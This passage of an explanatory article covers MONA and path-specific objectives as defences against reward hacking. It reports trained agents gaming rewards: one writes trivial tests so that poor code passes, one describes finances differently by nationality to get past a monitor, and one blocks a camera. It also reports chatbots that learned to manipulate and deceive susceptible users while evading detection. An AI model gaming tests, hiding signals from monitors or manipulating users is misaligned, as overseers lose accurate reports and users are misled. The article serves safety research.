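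r<sup>I</sup>(s, a) + r<sup>A</sup>(s, a),

where r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and r<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. An ordinary agent would add up the rewards it expects to collect in future. The MONA agent can plan ahead only in ways that the overseer finds promising.

The paper uses a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no control incentive over later states and rewards, while an ordinary agent has one over all of them. It cites the 2022 work on path-specific objectives as an earlier incentive analysis but derives MONA separately. MONA removes every path from the action through the future to the reward and keeps the path through the overseer's judgement. A path-specific objective removes fewer paths, because it keeps the later rewards and replaces only the protected variables.

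The two methods coincide in one case, the recommender with a frozen preference model. It uses a fixed-state path-specific objective, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe it as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment.

MONA was tested in three settings. In one, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and pass them with poor code. The MONA agent got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

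In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then judged it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary learner never triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same.

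The last setting is a grid world where a camera watches a hole and ends the episode once a box falls in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then got reward for pushing both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The source of the approval matters as much as a path-specific objective's baseline does. In the loan setting, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also tried calculating the approval by having a frozen copy of the decision maker finish the task and recording the result. The hidden signals came back, because a summary that leaked the nationality led the frozen copy to a better decision, so the agent's action again affected its reward through real consequences.

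The MONA paper lists ways of producing approval from safest to least safe, starting with an overseer who predicts how useful a step will be and ending with one who plays out the whole episode and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the grid-world experiment, also starts from the concern that MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes.

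MONA reduces performance because the agent will not learn excellent plans that the overseer cannot recognize as good. In 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. It also does not prevent reward hacks that take a single step, such as a chatbot telling users what they want to hear. A MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval.

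### Training on the reactions of users

That remaining gap matters for chatbots that learn from their users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. They report that the models could single out the more susceptible users and behave normally with the rest, making the problem hard to detect. Having another language model veto bad conversations during training did not always help, and sometimes encouraged subtler manipulation.

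A path-specific objective would not depend on detecting the manipulation, but no published study appears to have tried one on this problem. A first attempt would be practical with simulated users. The experimenter could copy the simulated user before the conversation, give the copy a plain default reply, and use the copy's state of mind as the baseline when scoring the chatbot's real reply. This would be harder with real users, since Farquhar and colleagues note that a designer has to observe at least part of the protected state, and beliefs are difficult to observe.

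The experimenter would also have to decide what to protect. Good answers and flattering ones both change what the user believes. If the objective protects all of the user's beliefs, the chatbot gets no credit for explaining anything, the same problem as in the guessing game. The experimenter could protect only the user's opinion of the chatbot. But a correct answer may also improve that opinion, and the chatbot would get no credit for that effect either.
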